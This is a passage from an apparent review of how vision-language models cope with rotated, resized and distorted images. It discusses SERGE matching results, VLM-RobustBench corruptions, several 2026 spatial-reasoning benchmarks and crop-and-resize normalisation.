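So it answered "no" to almost half of the pairs that did match. Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted only 13.7% of the matching pairs, and Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 2%. A program that always answered "no" would score 50%.

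Some of this bias came from the wording. Qiu and colleagues rephrased the question for Qwen2.5-VL-32B as a choice between "same character, but rotated" and "different characters". The model's accuracy on printed Latin letters rose from 53% to 90%, so most of its errors on those letters had little to do with geometry. On Omniglot, with the new wording, it accepted 89% of the matching pairs but rejected only 39% of the non-matching pairs. Gemini's scores varied by less than four points across wordings.

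### How far familiarity explains the results

Familiarity with the script clearly mattered when characters changed size. All six main models scored at least 95% on English letters, printed or handwritten, and between 74% and 83% on Omniglot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 71% of the matching pairs in Greek but only 4% in Braille. The complexity of the characters explained little of this difference, since its correlation with this model's accuracy was only −0.18.

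The rotation results only partly fit Qiu and colleagues' account, because familiarity with a script can't fully explain them. Gemini scored 89% on printed Latin letters but only 67% on handwritten English ones, which is lower than its score on Omniglot. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on Omniglot than on either set of English letters.

Another experiment suggests that the vision encoder's features already contain information about rotation. Qiu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features that four encoders produced for a character and its rotated copy. The classifier identified which of nine angles the copy had been rotated by with 78–93% accuracy, even for characters from scripts it had not trained on.

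They then trained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with plain descriptions, such as "a sketch of a dog". None of the training pictures was rotated for comparison with another. Yet the model then accepted 82% of matching rotated sketches, up from 13%, and still rejected every pair that did not match.

More data of the right kind helped here, as Radford and Gunasekar would predict. But the training and test sketches came from the same collection of seven subjects. The result suggests that a model gets better at comparing pictures as their content becomes familiar, which is different from learning a rule that covers any shape.

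### Matching is not classifying

A classifier only has to give both versions of a picture the same label. In SERGE, the model has to compare two pictures, so it could name a rotated dog correctly and still fail to recognise that one picture is a rotation of the other. Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to name the object in the same pairs, and at least 94.5% of the answers were correct in every style. However, the models could have identified the object from the unrotated original, which was also shown.

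Photographs can also be easy to match without using geometry, because colours alone may be enough to tell a dog on grass from a house. This could explain some of the gap between photographs and black characters on white.

The size test also covers only part of the zooming problem. Qiu and colleagues shrank the characters to between 10% and 90% of their original size and filled the rest of the frame with white. They did not enlarge any characters or test changes as small as 1%.

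### Ordinary pictures with distortions

In *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026), Saxena, Suglia and Minervini tested vision-language models on more ordinary content. They applied 49 alterations, most at three strengths, to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their main comparison covers nine models with 4 to 30 billion weights. The largest losses were on MMBench, where the models depended more on the pictures.

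How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a weak "glass blur", which scrambles pixels within small neighbourhoods, lowered it by 8.1. Strong elastic distortion, which bends the picture like rubber, lowered it by 23 to 29 points, depending on the model, and the strongest enlargement lowered it by 26 to 34. Heavy noise of the most harmful kind lowered it by at most about 14.

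Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is dividing pictures into patches. Bending or resampling a picture changes the local patterns in each patch, while darkening it does not.

The enlargement figure is hard to interpret because Saxena and colleagues do not say whether they cropped the enlarged pictures to the original size. At the strongest setting, a sixfold enlargement, cropping would have left only a thirty-sixth of the picture and made many questions unanswerable. The loss of up to 34 points would be much more surprising if they did not crop, since no part of the picture would have been missing. Enlarging by a factor of 1.5 lowered scores by less than five points.

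Some geometric changes harmed the models more than others. Flipping pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9, though mirroring can change the correct answer to a question about left and right. Plain rotations of up to 30 degrees were not among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models on MMBench.

Larger models within a family tended to lose slightly less on MMBench. This is weak evidence because there are only two or three sizes per family, and it concerns the number of weights, not the amount of training data.

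### Newer models

Models released in 2026 reason much better about space. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading systems in September. On reasoning about flat layouts, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 and people 95.8, while Claude Fable 5 scored 79.3. On three-dimensional scenes and several views, Astra scored 89.6 and people 94.1. The gap was wider on visual recognition, where Astra scored 77.0 and Fable 5 scored 71.5, compared with 98.9 for people.

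Changes of viewpoint remain difficult. In the *4MT-VLM* test (September 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every scene from the original viewpoint but only 31% from a rotated one. When the wrong alternatives were farther away, at a median of 31.4 metres instead of 6.8, its score rose to 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39% to 85%. Perin and Deny's theory also predicts fewer errors when the alternatives are easier to tell apart, though it concerns a much simpler learner.

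*WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test in which a model sees a scene and an action and has to work out how they relate to the result. GPT-5.4 was right 62.7% of the time when the layout of the starting scene was altered, and 95.5% of the time when only its appearance was altered. People scored 97.3% and 98.7%.

They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on about 22,700 such questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 89% on new questions of the same kind, and it reached 88% in types of place left out of the training. Accuracy improved much less on controlled changes to a scene. It rose only from 23% to 35% when the layout was altered, and reached only 42% when the appearance was altered, so the weakness was not purely geometric.

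Recognising an input before and after a transformation is also easier than predicting the transformation's result. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (June 2026) reports that many models can read a text both upright and upside down but cannot predict from the upright version what a half turn would produce.

In October 2026, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* tested whether models could estimate how a camera had moved, to within two degrees and two centimetres. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 97% of the time when the camera only turned and 77% when it only changed position, compared with 83% and 47% for Gemini 4. Neither model ever succeeded when the camera did both. The percentages are rough because there were only six to eight cases of each kind, but the drop to zero is large.

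None of these tests checks whether a model's answer changes when a photograph is enlarged by one per cent, so high scores on spatial reasoning do not rule out failures of this kind.

### Enlarging part of a picture before answering

A system does not need to learn every size if it can bring the object to a familiar size first. Suppose a program finds an object *r* pixels wide, cuts out a square 1.5 times as wide, and resizes the square to 224 pixels. The object's new width is

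224 × r / (1.5r) ≈ 149 pixels

The original width *r* cancels out, so in principle the classifier always sees objects of the same size.

This shifts the problem from classification to finding the object. If the object doubles in size, the square around it has to double too, so the program that finds the object must be equivariant to zoom. A square that is 10% too wide makes the object about 9% too small.

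Taesiri and colleagues found in their search that a suitable framing usually exists, but they used the correct label to pick it. A real system has to find the object itself, and current models vary greatly in how well they do this. In Rasheed and colleagues' object detection tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.7 and Claude Fable 5 31.1, compared with 78.4 for a dedicated detector. They also found that extra reasoning and specialist tools closed only some of the gaps between general-purpose systems and the best available references.

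Cropping may not remove the smallest instabilities. After a one per cent zoom, the program will probably place the square slightly differently, so the classifier will still receive different pixel values.

Some tasks also require looking at many places in turn, such as counting the separate regions of a drawing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) collects such tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%.
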